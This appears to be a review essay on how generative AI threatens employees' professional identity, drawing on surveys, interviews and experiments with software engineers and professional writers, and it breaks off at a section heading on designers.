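# Generative AI and professional identity at work: how employees' sense of expertise is threatened and what reduces the threat

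## What professional identity is and how a tool can threaten it

Professional identity is how people define themselves through their occupation, its skills, its values and its standing. A new tool can threaten it by taking over work that a person is proud of. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Work*, Selenko, Bankins and colleagues (2022) imagine a loan consultant at a large bank who takes pride in deciding on complex loans worth millions of euros, until management gives those decisions to an algorithm that is faster and more precise and that the consultant cannot understand. With generative AI, which produces text, code, images or other content on request, the consultant might keep the final decision, but a model would write in minutes the credit analysis that used to take days and that colleagues came to the consultant for.

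The bank has not dismissed anyone in either version. The consultant still has a salary but may have lost the work that made them a good loan consultant, both to themselves and to others. This is an identity threat, which is an experience a person judges harmful to the value, meaning or practice of an identity. Job insecurity is the fear of losing the job itself. *The impact of generative AI use on employees' psychological distress* describes it as concern about the job's continuity and stability. Either can occur without the other. A consultant with a guaranteed post until retirement can feel reduced to a clerk, and a temporary worker who never cared much for the job can fear dismissal without feeling that their identity is threatened. In practice the two often occur together, and questionnaires separate them less clearly than the definitions do.

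### Harm to value, meaning and practice

The definition of identity threat comes from *Under Threat* (Petriglieri, 2011), a theoretical review that covers technology among many other sources of threat. By this definition, an event threatens an identity only if the person appraises it as a sign of potential harm, so the same software can threaten one consultant but not another.

Petriglieri distinguishes harm to an identity's value, to its meanings and to its enactment, or practice. The value of the loan consultant's identity is harmed when branch managers stop asking for an opinion. Its meaning is harmed when the consultant can no longer define the role as judging borrowers and can't say what else it is. Its practice is harmed when there are no more difficult files to judge. One kind of harm can occur without the others. In IESE Insight's *From stress to success*, the management scholar Mailys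 George points out that employees may find the meaning of their work changing while they feel as valued as before and can still do the things that express who they are.

According to Petriglieri, people respond to a threatened identity by protecting it or changing it. They can protect it by disparaging the source of the threat ("the algorithm knows nothing about farmers"), concealing the identity, or trying to persuade others of its worth. They can change it by giving it less importance in their lives, revising what it means, or leaving it. For example, a consultant might revise its meaning by coming to see the job as advising clients rather than judging them, or leave it by retraining as a teacher. Identity work is the general term for such efforts to defend, repair or revise one's sense of who one is at work.

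Some studies have tested this theory, though few of them looked at AI. *Exploring the social identity threat response framework* collected personal narratives from 224 people and analysed 84 of the narratives in depth. It found initial support for Petriglieri's scheme and added three responses missing from it: taking constructive action, ignoring the threat and asking for help. People also reacted in much the same way to past harm and expected harm. This is relevant to AI at work because some employees are anticipating a change and others have been living with it for years.

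### Competence, autonomy and relatedness

Petriglieri's account is general enough to cover almost any threat to an identity, so it does not explain why a writing or coding tool in particular would threaten one. Hermann, Puntoni and Morewedge, in *GenAI and the psychology of work*, look for an explanation in self-determination theory, which dates from the 1980s and holds that motivation depends on three basic psychological needs. *The double-edged mechanism of organizational AI adoption on employee creativity* gives the usual definitions: competence is the belief that one can meet the demands of one's tasks and surroundings, autonomy is the feeling that one's actions come from one's own will, and relatedness is the sense of connection with others. When work frustrates these needs, the theory predicts stress, burnout, alienation and less creative performance.

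In *The Psychological Impact of Gen AI*, a Knowledge at Wharton podcast interview, Puntoni explained how generative AI can support or undermine each need. An employee who can now run advanced analyses by asking for them in ordinary language feels more competent, while someone who spent years learning to run them may wonder how valuable that skill still is. People gain autonomy when they can do alone what used to need a specialist's help, but lose it when they feel they must adopt the tool and hand parts of their work to it. The argument seems weakest for relatedness. A chatbot can fit into a team and provide something like company, but employees who see its introduction as hostile can become estranged from their team or firm.

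*Perceived Generative AI Complementarity in Relation to Job Engagement and Job Embeddedness* argues that employees also exercise autonomy when they decide what to ask a model and judge its output. Whether they end up with more or less autonomy depends on how the employer designs the work around the tool.

Managers seem to expect generative AI to both increase and erode employees' competence. *Why Gen AI Feels So Threatening to Workers* (Hermann et al., Harvard Business Review, 2026) cites a survey of senior decision-makers at large US companies, in which 89% said that generative AI enhances employees' skills, while 71% said it would cause skills to atrophy and would replace employees for at least some tasks. If everyone answered both questions, at least 60% must hold both views. The survey covered people who buy the tools, so it is weak evidence of how the people using them feel.

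Competence in this sense is close to self-efficacy, a person's confidence that they can do a task. In studies of AI, this usually means confidence in doing the task without AI. A tool can also affect two other things that are distinct from self-efficacy: psychological ownership, the feeling that a piece of work is one's own, and meaningful work, which researchers define as work a person finds purposeful and significant. A writer who edits a model's draft may still be confident that they could write such a text unaided, yet not feel that the text is their own. They may or may not still find their job meaningful.

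Hermann and colleagues name five strategies people use to cope when the tool frustrates these needs, and Puntoni gave an example of each on the podcast. The first, direct resolution, addresses the threat itself, as when an employee who feels incompetent takes a course in writing prompts and becomes good at using the tool. In symbolic self-completion, people remind themselves and others of what they contribute, like a consultant who stresses the human insights in a presentation. Dissociation means moving away from the technology. A graphic designer goes back to old-fashioned techniques or, in the destructive version, an employee behaves so that the AI fails. Escapism means disengaging, as when an employee lets the model do the work and scrolls on a phone. In fluid compensation, people find out what AI does badly and shift their effort and skills there.

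Some of these fit Petriglieri's scheme fairly well. The consultant praising human insight is protecting an identity, and the employee who moves into new kinds of work is starting to change one. But the list is a prediction drawn from earlier research on coping, not a count of what employees do. Puntoni himself sees a problem with the two strategies that look healthiest. Developers are building into the models much of what prompt courses taught, and nobody can say with confidence which abilities the technology will not acquire. An employee who retrains in what today's AI does badly may find that later models do it well.

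### What the AI does to the job

Selenko and colleagues start from what the technology does to tasks, rather than from employees' psychological needs. AI can complement existing tasks, replace them, or generate new ones. They argue that its effect on identity depends on which of these happens and on how this changes the "social fabric" of work, such as the make-up of teams and who has status in them. The effect also depends on the pace of change and on whether colleagues, employers and the occupation validate the new way of working.

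AI can threaten professional identity when it complements people's work as well as when it replaces it. In one example of complementing, a surgeon operates while AI analyses the video in real time, with shorter operations and better outcomes for patients. But such help can also require people to unlearn routines, and can change who counts as competent. Psychiatrists who come to rely on data management and on software engineers may see the clinic's hierarchy change. Replacement is the greater threat, because people can no longer do the work by which they defined themselves. Even so, employees may welcome it when the lost task kept them from being the professional they wanted to be, for instance because it carried a stigma or a high failure rate.

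Employees have mixed reactions to new tasks, such as training an algorithm or persuading colleagues to use its output. Some mourn their old work and avoid the new. Selenko and colleagues suggest that these employees adapt more readily if they can practise in a protected setting before anyone judges them.

This framework is based on a reading of earlier studies, most of them about technologies other than generative AI. It also works best when it is clear which task the technology has taken over, which is often hard to tell with a chatbot. Within an hour, a chatbot may check one paragraph, write the next and give its user the new task of verifying the sources, so it complements, replaces and creates work in the same document. The framework is still useful, but for analyzing a particular use of the tool rather than the tool as a whole.

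If the effect depends on how the work is arranged, employers and employees can alter it. Selenko and colleagues advise employers to replace tasks gradually, starting with those that matter least to identity. Changing the tasks, discretion or responsibilities that make up a job is called job redesign. Fortune (2023) described an example at the clothing retailer H&M, where employees had calculated discounts on declining products by hand. After automating this task, the company had them merchandise new products and analyse customer behaviour, and it renamed their teams to match. According to the article, the employees regained a sense of competence. This is one magazine's account of one firm, and the automation was not a chatbot, but it illustrates how an employer can replace an automated task with other work that employees can be good at.

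Employees also reshape their own jobs, which is called job crafting. They may move towards new challenges (approach crafting), for example by volunteering to test a model on difficult cases, or away from demands (avoidance crafting), for example by turning down any assignment that involves AI. The older idea of job crafting assumed that a job does not otherwise change while an employee reshapes it, that the line between person and machine is clear, and that only humans do the core thinking. *Approach or avoidance* argues that generative AI casts doubt on all three assumptions.

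Employee involvement means informing or consulting employees about how a technology is chosen and used, or giving them the right to decide. The weakest form is a memo explaining the new system, and the strongest would be a vote on whether to buy it. The AWARE framework, advice to managers that Hermann, Puntoni and Morewedge adapted for Knowledge at Wharton, falls between the two because it asks employers to let staff help identify uses for AI.

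### Measuring the threat

Researchers mostly measure identity threat by asking people how much they agree with a set of statements. The most careful set follows Petriglieri's three harms. George, Strauss and colleagues (2023) list all 19 statements, as presented to teachers, in the supplement to *When "Who I Am" Is Under Threat*. They first asked the teachers to think about technological change and the rise of online teaching. Five statements concern value ("I feel that my identity as a teacher is devalued by others"), eight concern meaning ("I am no longer sure what it means to be a teacher") and six concern practice ("I worry that I cannot behave in the way a teacher behaves"). They used separate questions to measure consequences, including exhaustion and thoughts of leaving the profession.

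The answers of 500 teachers support the claim that the harms are distinct. The value statements correlated with one another at 0.58 to 0.75, where 1 is a perfect correlation, but with the practice statements at only 0.28 to 0.46. On a scale from 1 to 5, the statement that being a teacher used to mean something different averaged 3.1, about the midpoint, while worry about being unable to show people that one is a teacher averaged 1.8. A single overall score would have hidden this difference. For many of these teachers, the technology had unsettled what the job meant but had hardly stopped them from doing it.

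*The rise of artificial intelligence* (Mirbabaie, Brünker and colleagues, 2021) reports a survey that dealt with AI directly. The survey is dated, because it appeared about a year before ChatGPT and its respondents had older, narrower systems in mind. Its three predictors of threat are still worth examining: changes to work, loss of status, and "AI identity", the extent to which people see working with AI as part of who they are.

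The team searched the literature for possible causes of threat, then surveyed 303 employees, about two thirds of them in the United Kingdom, all with some experience of AI at work or in private life. The threat scale included statements such as "Using AI makes me feel that I do things poorly." The average answer was 2.4 out of 7, so most people reported little threat. The team then used a statistical model to estimate how strongly each factor was associated with threat when the others were held constant. The table shows those estimates alongside the plain correlations.

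| Factor | Estimate, others held constant | Correlation with threat |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of status | 0.55 | 0.71 |
| Changes to work | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| AI identity | −0.18 | −0.25 |
| Threat to job security | 0.11 (not significant) | 0.55 |
| Loss of skills or expertise | 0.03 (not significant) | 0.61 |
| Autonomy at work | −0.04 (not significant) | −0.39 |
| Control over one's schedule | −0.09 (not significant) | −0.25 |

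Mirbabaie and colleagues conclude that fear of losing skills or the job does not seem to influence the threat, at least among people who already know AI. The second column shows that both fears correlated quite strongly with threat, which makes this conclusion hard to accept. They drop out of the model because fear of losing skills correlated at 0.81 with fear of losing status, and the model attributes the shared effect to status. The status scale also includes a statement about losing competence and another about the system deciding everything, while one third of the threat statements are about peers thinking less of someone for using AI. Fear of losing status therefore predicts threat partly because the two scales cover similar things.

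Of the three predictors, "changes to work" has the weakest evidence. The statements used to measure it are about gaining responsibility, and one of them is that AI makes the respondent's job more important. This predictor had almost no relation to threat on its own, and the link appeared only after the statistical adjustment. The evidence for "AI identity" looks stronger, but it may only mean that people who are enthusiastic about AI do not feel threatened by it. Also, 159 of the respondents did not use AI at work and had to imagine its introduction.

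After the survey, the team interviewed six men who had led or taken part in introducing AI at their companies. The interviewees endorsed every factor in the model. Four called loss of control especially important, and three named job security, though neither factor had been statistically significant in the survey. These results don't necessarily contradict each other, because the interviewees were mostly describing other people's fears and the interviewers had shown them the list of factors beforehand.

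Interviews can show what employees find threatening, in their own words, and how the threat develops over months. They cannot show how common it is, and people may be wrong about why they feel diminished. A one-time survey can measure how common a feeling is, if the sample resembles the workforce, and which feelings occur together. It cannot show whether AI makes people feel that they are losing status or people already uneasy about their status take a dark view of AI. Asking the same people before and after a change, as George recommends to employers, helps, though other things at the firm may have changed in the meantime. Only a randomized experiment deals with this problem properly. Because chance decides who gets the tool, the groups differ at the start only by luck, and a difference at the end that is too large to be luck can be attributed to the tool. But experiments are usually less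 realistic. Many last an hour and use a task that nobody has built a career on, such as writing a product description for a few dollars, which is unlikely to threaten anyone's professional identity. Trials inside companies are closer to real work, but they typically measure output and time, not identity, unless researchers add questions about it.

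## Software engineers: what juniors and seniors say they lose

Software engineers judge themselves and one another largely by the code they write, and generative AI can now write much of it. For *Generative AI in the Software Engineering Domain*, Schmitt, Gajos and Mokryn (2024) asked engineers at a medium-sized American company how this affected their professional identity. One junior told them that an engineer can tell who has written their own code and whose skills are improving.

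### One company in the summer of 2023

The company, which the researchers call SoftCloud, sells software for monitoring other firms' IT systems. In May and June 2023 the researchers surveyed all its engineering staff, including managers, and half of them replied (35 people). From June to August they interviewed 11 engineers for about 45 minutes each: six juniors with less than five years' experience and five seniors with more. They first coded the transcripts in the engineers' own terms, then used the three needs of self-determination theory to organise the findings.

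Most people had ChatGPT in mind, which was then less than a year old. Company policy prohibited using it for official work, but management ran hackathons on generative AI and clearly wanted staff to explore it. Eight of the 11 interviewees had used generative AI, at least one of them only outside work. Of the 28 survey respondents who said how often they used it, 13 said never and two said frequently.

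The juniors liked the tool's speed but worried about its effect on their competence. One said that going straight to ChatGPT "harms me in the long run" because it skips the effort of working a problem out. They used it only for dull, limited tasks and described it as just another tool. One said it gave the same answer as Google, 20 minutes sooner. The seniors did not report a similar threat to their competence. They saw few uses for the model in their work and stressed its limits and the risk of leaking data. One senior, however, said that a week's work now took three or four days.

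When discussing autonomy, juniors talked about ownership and seniors about responsibility. A junior who spends 40 hours a week on code wanted to take some pride in it and not have it all "spit out of the machine". A senior pointed out that when the model gives a junior bad advice, somebody experienced has to catch it. People in both groups tended to see automation as a threat to other people's jobs rather than their own. One junior said that people ask ChatGPT to write scripts, "which is, in fact, my entire job", and then explained why they would not trust it to do that job. Another worried about future entry-level engineers. Seniors named junior posts and customer support as the jobs under threat.

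Juniors and seniors also felt they were losing touch with each other. Juniors saw seniors as stuck in an old way of programming but still wanted to learn from them, and one junior said a human teacher's jokes and emotions help people learn. Seniors thought juniors used the tools carelessly. One senior described having to stop people from using Copilot, a coding assistant, partly to keep them from adding code they did not understand to the product.

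Schmitt and colleagues conclude that this self-protection preserves skill because juniors who limit their use of the tool keep learning, contrary to the common fear that AI will deskill them. Their interviews cannot establish this, since nobody tested the juniors' skills and some of the limited use was due to a policy against using ChatGPT for official work. The findings seem preliminary, and Schmitt, Gajos and Mokryn (2025) used the words "Preliminary Insights" in the subtitle when they presented the study again at a conference, in *Tensions of Occupational Identity and Patterns of Identity Protection*.

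The juniors' worry is better supported. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, ran a randomized trial with 52 mostly junior engineers who all coded regularly in Python. Some coded with an AI assistant and some by hand. The AI group did not finish significantly faster, and it scored 17% lower on a quiz about concepts participants had used a few minutes earlier. Participants who asked the assistant for explanations showed a better understanding of the material. But they had chosen to work that way, and people who ask for explanations may learn more with or without AI.

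Two publications from 2026 deal with the same kind of identity work. *Identity Threats of GenAI* (Cao, Werder and colleagues, 2026) is an exploratory qualitative study of software professionals that describes their responses as defensive or adaptive. The abstract gives neither the number of participants nor the tools they used. *Role and Identity Work of Software Engineering Professionals* (Melegati, 2026) is an agenda for future research and has no participants. All three publications hold that generative AI makes engineers reconsider who they are at work, and all connect this with how engineers learn. Their agreement adds little evidence, because the only known sample size among them is 11 interviewees.

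Schmitt and colleagues attribute engineers' reactions to seniority, while Melegati argues that a person's role, such as developer or tester, may matter as well. He cites a survey of 220 professionals in four countries in which a major drawback of a testing career was being seen as "a second-class citizen". If a model writes the code and developers check it, developers will be doing work that many of them look down on, while testers' skills may be in demand. The effects of seniority and role can't be separated at SoftCloud, because juniors mostly wrote scripts and interface components, while seniors reviewed code, mentored and built prototypes. Seniors' reactions could therefore reflect the fact that their jobs involved less coding, rather than their experience.

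The two papers also differ, mostly in emphasis, on how far engineers can be left to protect themselves. Schmitt and colleagues credit engineers' own restraint with preserving skills, but they also want employers to give juniors more time with seniors. Cao and colleagues put more of the burden on employers, recommending that they tailor learning to each person, help shape the new professional identity, revise how they evaluate performance, and have leaders argue for the change.

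### From writing code to specifying and reviewing it

In 2023 engineers mostly used ChatGPT to answer questions and did the rest of the work themselves. *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent* (2026) defines a coding agent as a large language model combined with a general-purpose coding harness, as in Claude Code or OpenAI Codex. The harness lets the model read and change files and run programs. Agents can now finish tasks that would take a skilled engineer a day or more.

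Suppose SoftCloud's customers want a warning before a server's disk fills up, an invented task but similar to what such companies build. In 2022 a junior engineer might have spent three days reading the code behind the existing alerts, asking a senior why it checked each server every five minutes, writing a function to project disk use a week ahead, getting it wrong twice and writing tests. A senior would then have reviewed the 200 lines and argued with the junior about one of them. By the end the junior would have understood how alerts worked, and the senior would have had a good idea of what the junior could do.

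With an agent, the engineer spends the first hour specifying which servers to cover, how far ahead to look and which files to leave alone. The agent reads the existing code, writes the function and the tests, runs them, fixes what fails and returns 600 lines before lunch, which the engineer then has to read. All the tests pass, but the agent has counted missing readings as zero disk use, so a server that stops reporting will never trigger a warning. The tests do not cover this case. An engineer who has built alerts by hand might notice the error, but one who has only used an agent to build them might miss it and would still have to answer for the change.

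Alami, Paja and Tiwari (2026), in *The Psychological Costs of Artificial Intelligence Adoption in Software Engineering*, cite earlier research that uses the term "supervisory engineering work" for directing, evaluating and correcting what AI produces. They interviewed 21 people at a large Danish software company a year after it began promoting AI. The interviewees used tools ranging from chatbots and coding assistants to agents, and the company had appointed "AI ambassadors" and given staff a "maturity model" for assessing their own use. Interviewees said they were anxious about being accountable for code they had not written, felt their identity as craftspeople had been disrupted, and found less meaning and satisfaction in their work. They also said their mental workload was heavier and the future distressed them. Some kept up routines to preserve their skills, some came to see their profession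 differently, and others resigned themselves to the changes.

Few of these people opposed AI, and the losses appeared among both light users and those who worked with agents. An employer that looks for identity threat only among staff who refuse to use AI will therefore miss much of it. Russo (2026) also interviewed 21 engineers, in different roles and organizations, for *Out of Place in My Own Work*. He describes engineers who work faster with generative AI but feel less like engineers, and he reports similar complaints about identity, recognition and lost meaning.

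Reviewing can be tiring in itself. In *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026), a collection of practitioners' views, one person reports that reading AI-generated code for a few hours is more draining than writing code for twice as long. Others complain that they have no author to ask when they can't see why the code was written a certain way. People who volunteer opinions on code review are probably not typical engineers, but their complaint about missing authors fits the accountability anxiety in Denmark.

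Even experienced engineers can end up responsible for code they do not understand. In *Beyond the Prompt*, Qiao, Haque and Hundhausen (2026) watched ten experienced developers use GitHub Copilot on an unfamiliar codebase, then compared how well the code worked with how well each developer could explain it. The two measures agreed for eight of them. Of the other two, one produced code that passed most of the tests but could not explain how it worked, while the other gave a good explanation of code that passed only a few. A manager who looked only at test results would have misjudged which of the two understood their code.

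The most detailed account of engineers who use agents heavily comes from Anthropic (2025), which sells the agent they used, Claude Code. In August 2025 the company surveyed 132 of its own engineers and researchers and interviewed 53 of them. They were using Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4, which newer models have since overtaken. On average they said they used Claude in about 60% of their work, but more than half could "fully delegate" no more than a fifth of it. They tended to hand over tasks that were boring or easy to check and keep design decisions for themselves. One said that the more exciting a task was, the less likely they were to give it to Claude.

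The engineers had mixed feelings about the craft. One had thought they enjoyed writing code but found that they enjoyed what they got out of it. Another missed parts of writing code. Some valued being able to take on work outside their specialty, while others feared losing the deep skills they needed to check the model's output. These engineers were telling their employer about its main product, which they work alongside the people building, so they are probably more favourable to it than most engineers, and their regrets are stronger evidence than their enthusiasm.

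### Recognition by colleagues

An engineer can be confident in their own skill and still lose standing if colleagues credit the AI instead. In Petriglieri's terms, this harms the value of the identity. The harm depends on what other people think, which researchers can test experimentally without making anyone feel threatened.

Ghosh, Hassenzahl and Sadeghian (2026) interviewed 24 people between January and April 2024 for *AI in the Workplace*, a study in the *Proceedings of the ACM on Human-Computer Interaction*. They asked about job decency, meaning minimum conditions such as hours, pay and security, and about meaningfulness. Eight participants worked in IT, eight worked in restaurants and bars, and eight were doctors. The IT workers already used tools like ChatGPT or GitHub Copilot, but the questions about the future concerned an AI that each person imagined, which for some was a robot.

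According to the summary of results, IT workers expected to lose credit and social image, but most of them individually expected no change. Six of the eight expected as much appreciation as before and two expected less. On social image, five foresaw no change, one foresaw a decline and one worried that their AI might post something offensive. The researchers counted a group as expecting decline when its answers were split between decline and no change, even if most of its members expected no change.

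Four of the eight doctors expected less credit. One explained that doctors win respect by remembering details about a patient that others have missed, and that nobody would stand out if the AI reminded everyone. By contrast, all eight service workers expected their social standing to rise because people would know they could work with AI, although four also expected less recognition at work. People may therefore lose most from AI when their standing depends on a rare ability that the tool makes common.

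Acar, Gai and colleagues (2025), in *Research*, describe an experiment in which 1,026 engineers evaluated the same Python code. Some read that its author had used AI, and others that the author had not. Those who read that the author had used AI rated the author's competence 9% lower, and the penalty was larger for women and older workers. The experiment took place at a large technology company. Hujber's *Employee use and perceived impacts on their competence* reports that only 41% of 28,696 engineers there had tried the company's AI coding tool in its first year, including 43% of men and 31% of women. In a further survey of 919 engineers, those who expected a greater penalty used AI less, though people who dislike a tool may also be more likely to think it would harm their reputation.

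*Where AI Use Is Normalized* (Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues, 2026), a later experiment at Microsoft, found no such penalty. In October and November 2025, 447 of the company's engineers each reviewed four pieces of code. The researchers randomly varied whether the accompanying message said that AI had assisted with the code and whether the author was a junior ("Level 1") or senior ("Principal") engineer. Saying that AI had assisted lowered ratings of the author's competence by 0.03 standard deviations, which is indistinguishable from zero. The 95% confidence interval ran from a penalty of 0.13 to a gain of 0.06, which excludes a penalty as large as the earlier one, about 0.28 on the same scale.

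The reviewers' own use of AI most likely explains the difference. Almost 98% of the Microsoft engineers used AI to write code. Butler and colleagues point out that in the earlier experiment, almost all of the penalty came from reviewers who had not adopted AI. If so, the stigma should fade as more colleagues adopt it. But thirteen experiments by Schilke and Reimann, in work ranging from analytics to creative writing, found that people were trusted less when they disclosed using AI. The effect was smaller among evaluators who favoured technology, but it did not disappear.

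The Microsoft result also has weaknesses. The disclosure was one sentence in a short message, and the researchers did not check directly whether each reviewer had noticed it. Each reviewer saw two authors who had used AI and two who had not, so some may have guessed the study's purpose and tried to be fair. The disclosure also described AI as assisting a human author, and reviewers might judge an engineer more harshly for submitting code written entirely by an agent. In an experiment that predates today's language models, engineers rejected code more often when it was labeled as machine-produced.

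### Whether seniority protects

The SoftCloud interviews suggest that experience protects people, at least from feeling less competent. Desikan (2026), in *Cognitive Debt and AI Vampires*, similarly argues that the developers who benefit from AI tools tend to be senior and from the Global North. Hale (2026), in *AI is changing what it means to be a software developer*, reports a study in which junior developers feared for their long-term careers, though this fear is closer to job insecurity than to identity threat.

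Seniors also get more credit for the same work. In the Microsoft experiment, reviewers rated authors labelled "Principal" 0.18 standard deviations more competent than those labelled "Level 1", and rated the identical code as better too. Junior and senior reviewers alike did this, whether or not the author had used AI. A senior title therefore helps engineers generally, rather than specifically protecting them from being marked down for using the tool.

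Five interviews with seniors cannot establish how common a feeling is. Even if 45% of all senior engineers felt their competence threatened, a random sample of five would include none of them about one time in twenty. The five SoftCloud seniors were also not a random sample, because they all came from one firm, where clients' data and a cautious legal department gave them good reasons to avoid ChatGPT.

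The survey at the same firm does not fit the interviews very well. It asked whether people had various worries about using ChatGPT or a similar tool at work. These are the numbers who agreed somewhat or strongly:

| Worry about using the tool | Juniors | Seniors |
|---|---|---|
| My work becomes less authentic | 7 of 11 | 3 of 15 |
| My colleagues would view me as less skilled | 1 of 11 | 5 of 15 |
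| My superiors would view me as less skilled | 1 of 11 | 6 of 15 |
| I view myself as less skilled | 2 of 11 | 4 of 15 |

Juniors worried more about whether the work was really theirs, which matches what they said about ownership. Seniors worried more about looking less skilled to others, and were no less likely than juniors to feel less skilled themselves. The numbers are so small that one or two different answers would change these comparisons. Still, they don't support the idea that seniority protects people's sense of competence, and they weakly suggest that people with a reputation for expertise have more to lose by being seen using the tool.

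Larger surveys cover different questions. *How tech workers are feeling in 2026* (Segal and Rachitsky, 2026) describes a workforce in which half feel amplified by AI and half feel shaken and less sure of their value. The respondents were tech workers in general, not only engineers. If engineers are split similarly, those who feel shaken are probably not all juniors.

The seniors' reasons for feeling safe have also weakened over time. In 2023 they said that the model could not do their kind of work and that somebody had to supervise the juniors who used it. Agents have made the first reason much weaker. The second still holds because someone must check what agents produce, but this checking does not guarantee that seniors will keep working with other people. One of the SoftCloud seniors estimated that senior staff spent 10 to 15% of the year mentoring. At Anthropic two years later, employees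 were first asking Claude the questions they used to ask colleagues, and one employee found it sad that junior people came to them less often.

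## Writers and designers: treating AI as a rival, a partner or both

Like the engineers at Anthropic, some writers now turn to AI for things they used to get from other people, while others compete with it. *AI Rivalry as a Craft* (Varanasi, Wiesenfeld and Nov, 2025) describes both, based on interviews between March and June 2024 with 25 writing professionals, who had 17 years' experience on average and had known generative AI for at least a year. A screenwriter who saw AI as the competitor said that letting it do the work would make them "miserable inside" and that they could only stay relevant by opposing the tools. A paralegal who was competing with other people said that AI made them more competitive and that those who did not use it were "at a serious disadvantage".

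The writers who resisted AI built up skills they considered human, showed clients and readers that a person had done the work, and sometimes found a niche. NYU Tandon's *Rivalry and Collaboration Attitudes* (2026), a summary of the research from New York University's engineering school, gives the example of writing rooted in a particular community or place, which AI does badly. Varanasi and colleagues call this kind of resistance "AI rivalry". Writers who embraced AI gave it their tedious tasks, and sometimes difficult but essential ones, and took on the new work of managing it. In the team's analysis, the resisters reshaped both their identity and their working practices, while the embracers changed only their practices.

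### The survey of 403 writers

In *Investigating Writing Professionals' Relationships with Generative AI*, Varanasi, Nov and Wiesenfeld (2026) surveyed writers in the United States to learn whether those who see AI as a rival fare any better, which twenty-five interviews cannot show. They recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and kept the answers of 403 people with full-time writing jobs, most often in marketing, publishing and IT. They sought out people with positive and negative views of AI, so the sample can't be used to estimate how common each attitude is.

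Six statements measured rivalry, including "I consider Generative AI to be a rival at work." Three came from a scale for rivalry between people, for example in sport, and three from the earlier interviews. Three other statements measured collaboration, including "To achieve positive results in work, I must collaborate with Generative AI." A writer could agree with both sets. On a scale from 1 to 7, rivalry averaged 3.8 and collaboration 4.9. The quoted collaboration statement is slightly odd, because a writer whose employer insists on AI could agree with it without thinking of AI as a partner.

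The team compared these attitudes with four outcomes. Job crafting covered changes writers had made to their tasks, relationships and view of their role since generative AI arrived. Writers rated their own productivity and satisfaction, using statements such as "I managed my time well." For skill maintenance, they reported how much their effort to develop each of 21 skills had changed since they started using generative AI. The team did not test the skills themselves. It argues that people often don't notice their skills declining, or play it down, so questions about effort give a better indication. That seems reasonable, but a writer can put more effort into a skill simply because the job has become harder.

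The table shows the difference in each outcome, in standard deviations, between writers who are one standard deviation apart on one attitude but match on the other attitude, age, sex and education.

| Outcome | Rivalry | Collaboration |
|---|---|---|
| Effort put into skills, overall | 0.23 | 0.08 (not significant) |
| Cognitive skills | 0.14 | 0.13 |
| Writing skills | 0.21 | 0.00 (not significant) |
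| Social skills | 0.24 | 0.07 (not significant) |
| Tacit skills (know-how that is hard to put into words) | 0.23 | 0.08 (not significant) |
| Changing one's tasks | 0.22 | 0.48 |
| Changing one's working relationships | 0.30 | 0.23 |
| Changing how one sees the role | 0.23 | 0.38 |
| Approach crafting | 0.27 | 0.35 |
| Avoidance crafting | 0.21 | 0.38 |
| Productivity | 0.05 (not significant) | 0.31 |
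| Satisfaction | 0.01 (not significant) | 0.19 |

Seeing AI as a rival was associated with more effort on every kind of skill, and seeing it as a collaborator with higher productivity and satisfaction. Most of these associations are modest. Together with age, sex and education, the two attitudes explain about a third of the variation in how much writers had changed their tasks, but only 6.5% of the variation in skill effort and under 5% in satisfaction.

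The study's figures do not support one of its main claims. According to the abstract, the benefits of collaboration come "at the cost of long-term skill deterioration", and NYU Tandon reports that collaborative writers invested less in maintaining their skills. The team had predicted a negative link between collaboration and effort on skills, but found no link for writing skills and a small positive one for cognitive skills. Collaboration came with little of the extra effort that rivalry did, but that does not mean writers let their skills decline.

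### Why rivalry might preserve skill and cost output

The team expected rivalry with AI to go with more skill maintenance but less satisfaction, and with a smaller gain in productivity than collaboration. They reasoned that people lose skills they stop using, and keep them by practising well beyond first mastery. For example, two copywriters might each have to write ten product pages by Friday. One has a model draft all ten, corrects them and finishes by Wednesday. The other sees the model as a rival and spends the whole week writing every page, trying to find an angle the model wouldn't produce, and so gets ten more rounds of practice at finding one. The team also reasoned that rivalry can make every piece of work feel like a contest, which is tiring.

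The answers did not show the expected strain. Seeing AI as a rival had almost no relation, positive or negative, to satisfaction or productivity, so writers who see it that way seem mostly to miss a gain in output rather than produce less. Even that is uncertain, because a writer who finishes early may feel productive regardless of the quality of the work.

The writers' own accounts suggest that attitude is only part of the explanation. A healthcare copywriter described contract work for an agency that required AI. The writing was formulaic, the AI took some of the "spark" out of it, and the copywriter put in less energy than before. A technical writer had stopped memorising style guides because AI could check consistency. More worryingly, some had given up on skills they had never fully developed, since AI could fill the gaps. Collaborators and rivals often named the same skills as worth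 working on, especially storytelling, but collaborators wanted to complement the AI, while rivals wanted to outperform it or other writers who relied on it.

### Holding both attitudes

Varanasi and colleagues also sorted the writers into four groups: 146 scored high on both attitudes, 108 high only on collaboration, 84 high only on rivalry and 65 low on both. Writers high on both reported more effort on their skills than those low on both, by about half a point on the seven-point scale, and no other group differed reliably from the low scorers on this measure. Compared with the low scorers, writers high on both also rated their productivity 0.46 points higher, but the purely collaborative writers rated theirs 0.75 points higher and were the only group to report significantly higher satisfaction.

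An NYU Tandon headline said writers need both attitudes "to Thrive in the Age of AI", which overstates the findings. The purely collaborative writers reported the highest productivity and satisfaction, and the four groups did not differ reliably in how much effort they put into writing skills. Writers who hold both attitudes may get some of the benefits of each, but the combination did not explain skill effort any better than the two attitudes did separately.

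Some people also tend to agree with any statement in a questionnaire. The group high on both attitudes had the highest scores for both approach crafting and avoidance crafting, as you would expect if it contained many such people. The team found that a single factor accounted for only 18% of the variation across all the answers. This makes the problem less likely to be serious, though the check is crude.

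Participants answered the survey only once, so it cannot show that either attitude causes any of the outcomes. The reverse is quite plausible. A writer who has spent years on their craft, and still works at it, has more to lose to a machine and may see AI as a rival for that reason. Likewise, someone who already likes their job and manages their time well may find it easier to see a new tool as a partner.

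A writer's job could also produce both their attitude to AI and the outcome. Poets and authors were concentrated among the writers high on rivalry and low on collaboration, while technical writers, business writers and editors of search-optimised text mostly fell into the two collaborative groups. The team reports that the results changed little when the statistical model included role and industry. But employers' policies also differed between the groups. Of the writers high on both attitudes, 59% said that their workplace encouraged AI, while 23% of those high only on rivalry said that theirs discouraged it. An editor in advertising said that the firm's writers now draft with AI, and that the editor's own job of adding a human touch takes "almost" more effort than before. This editor may be working harder because of the new workflow, whatever they think of AI.

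### Designers and the ownership of ideas

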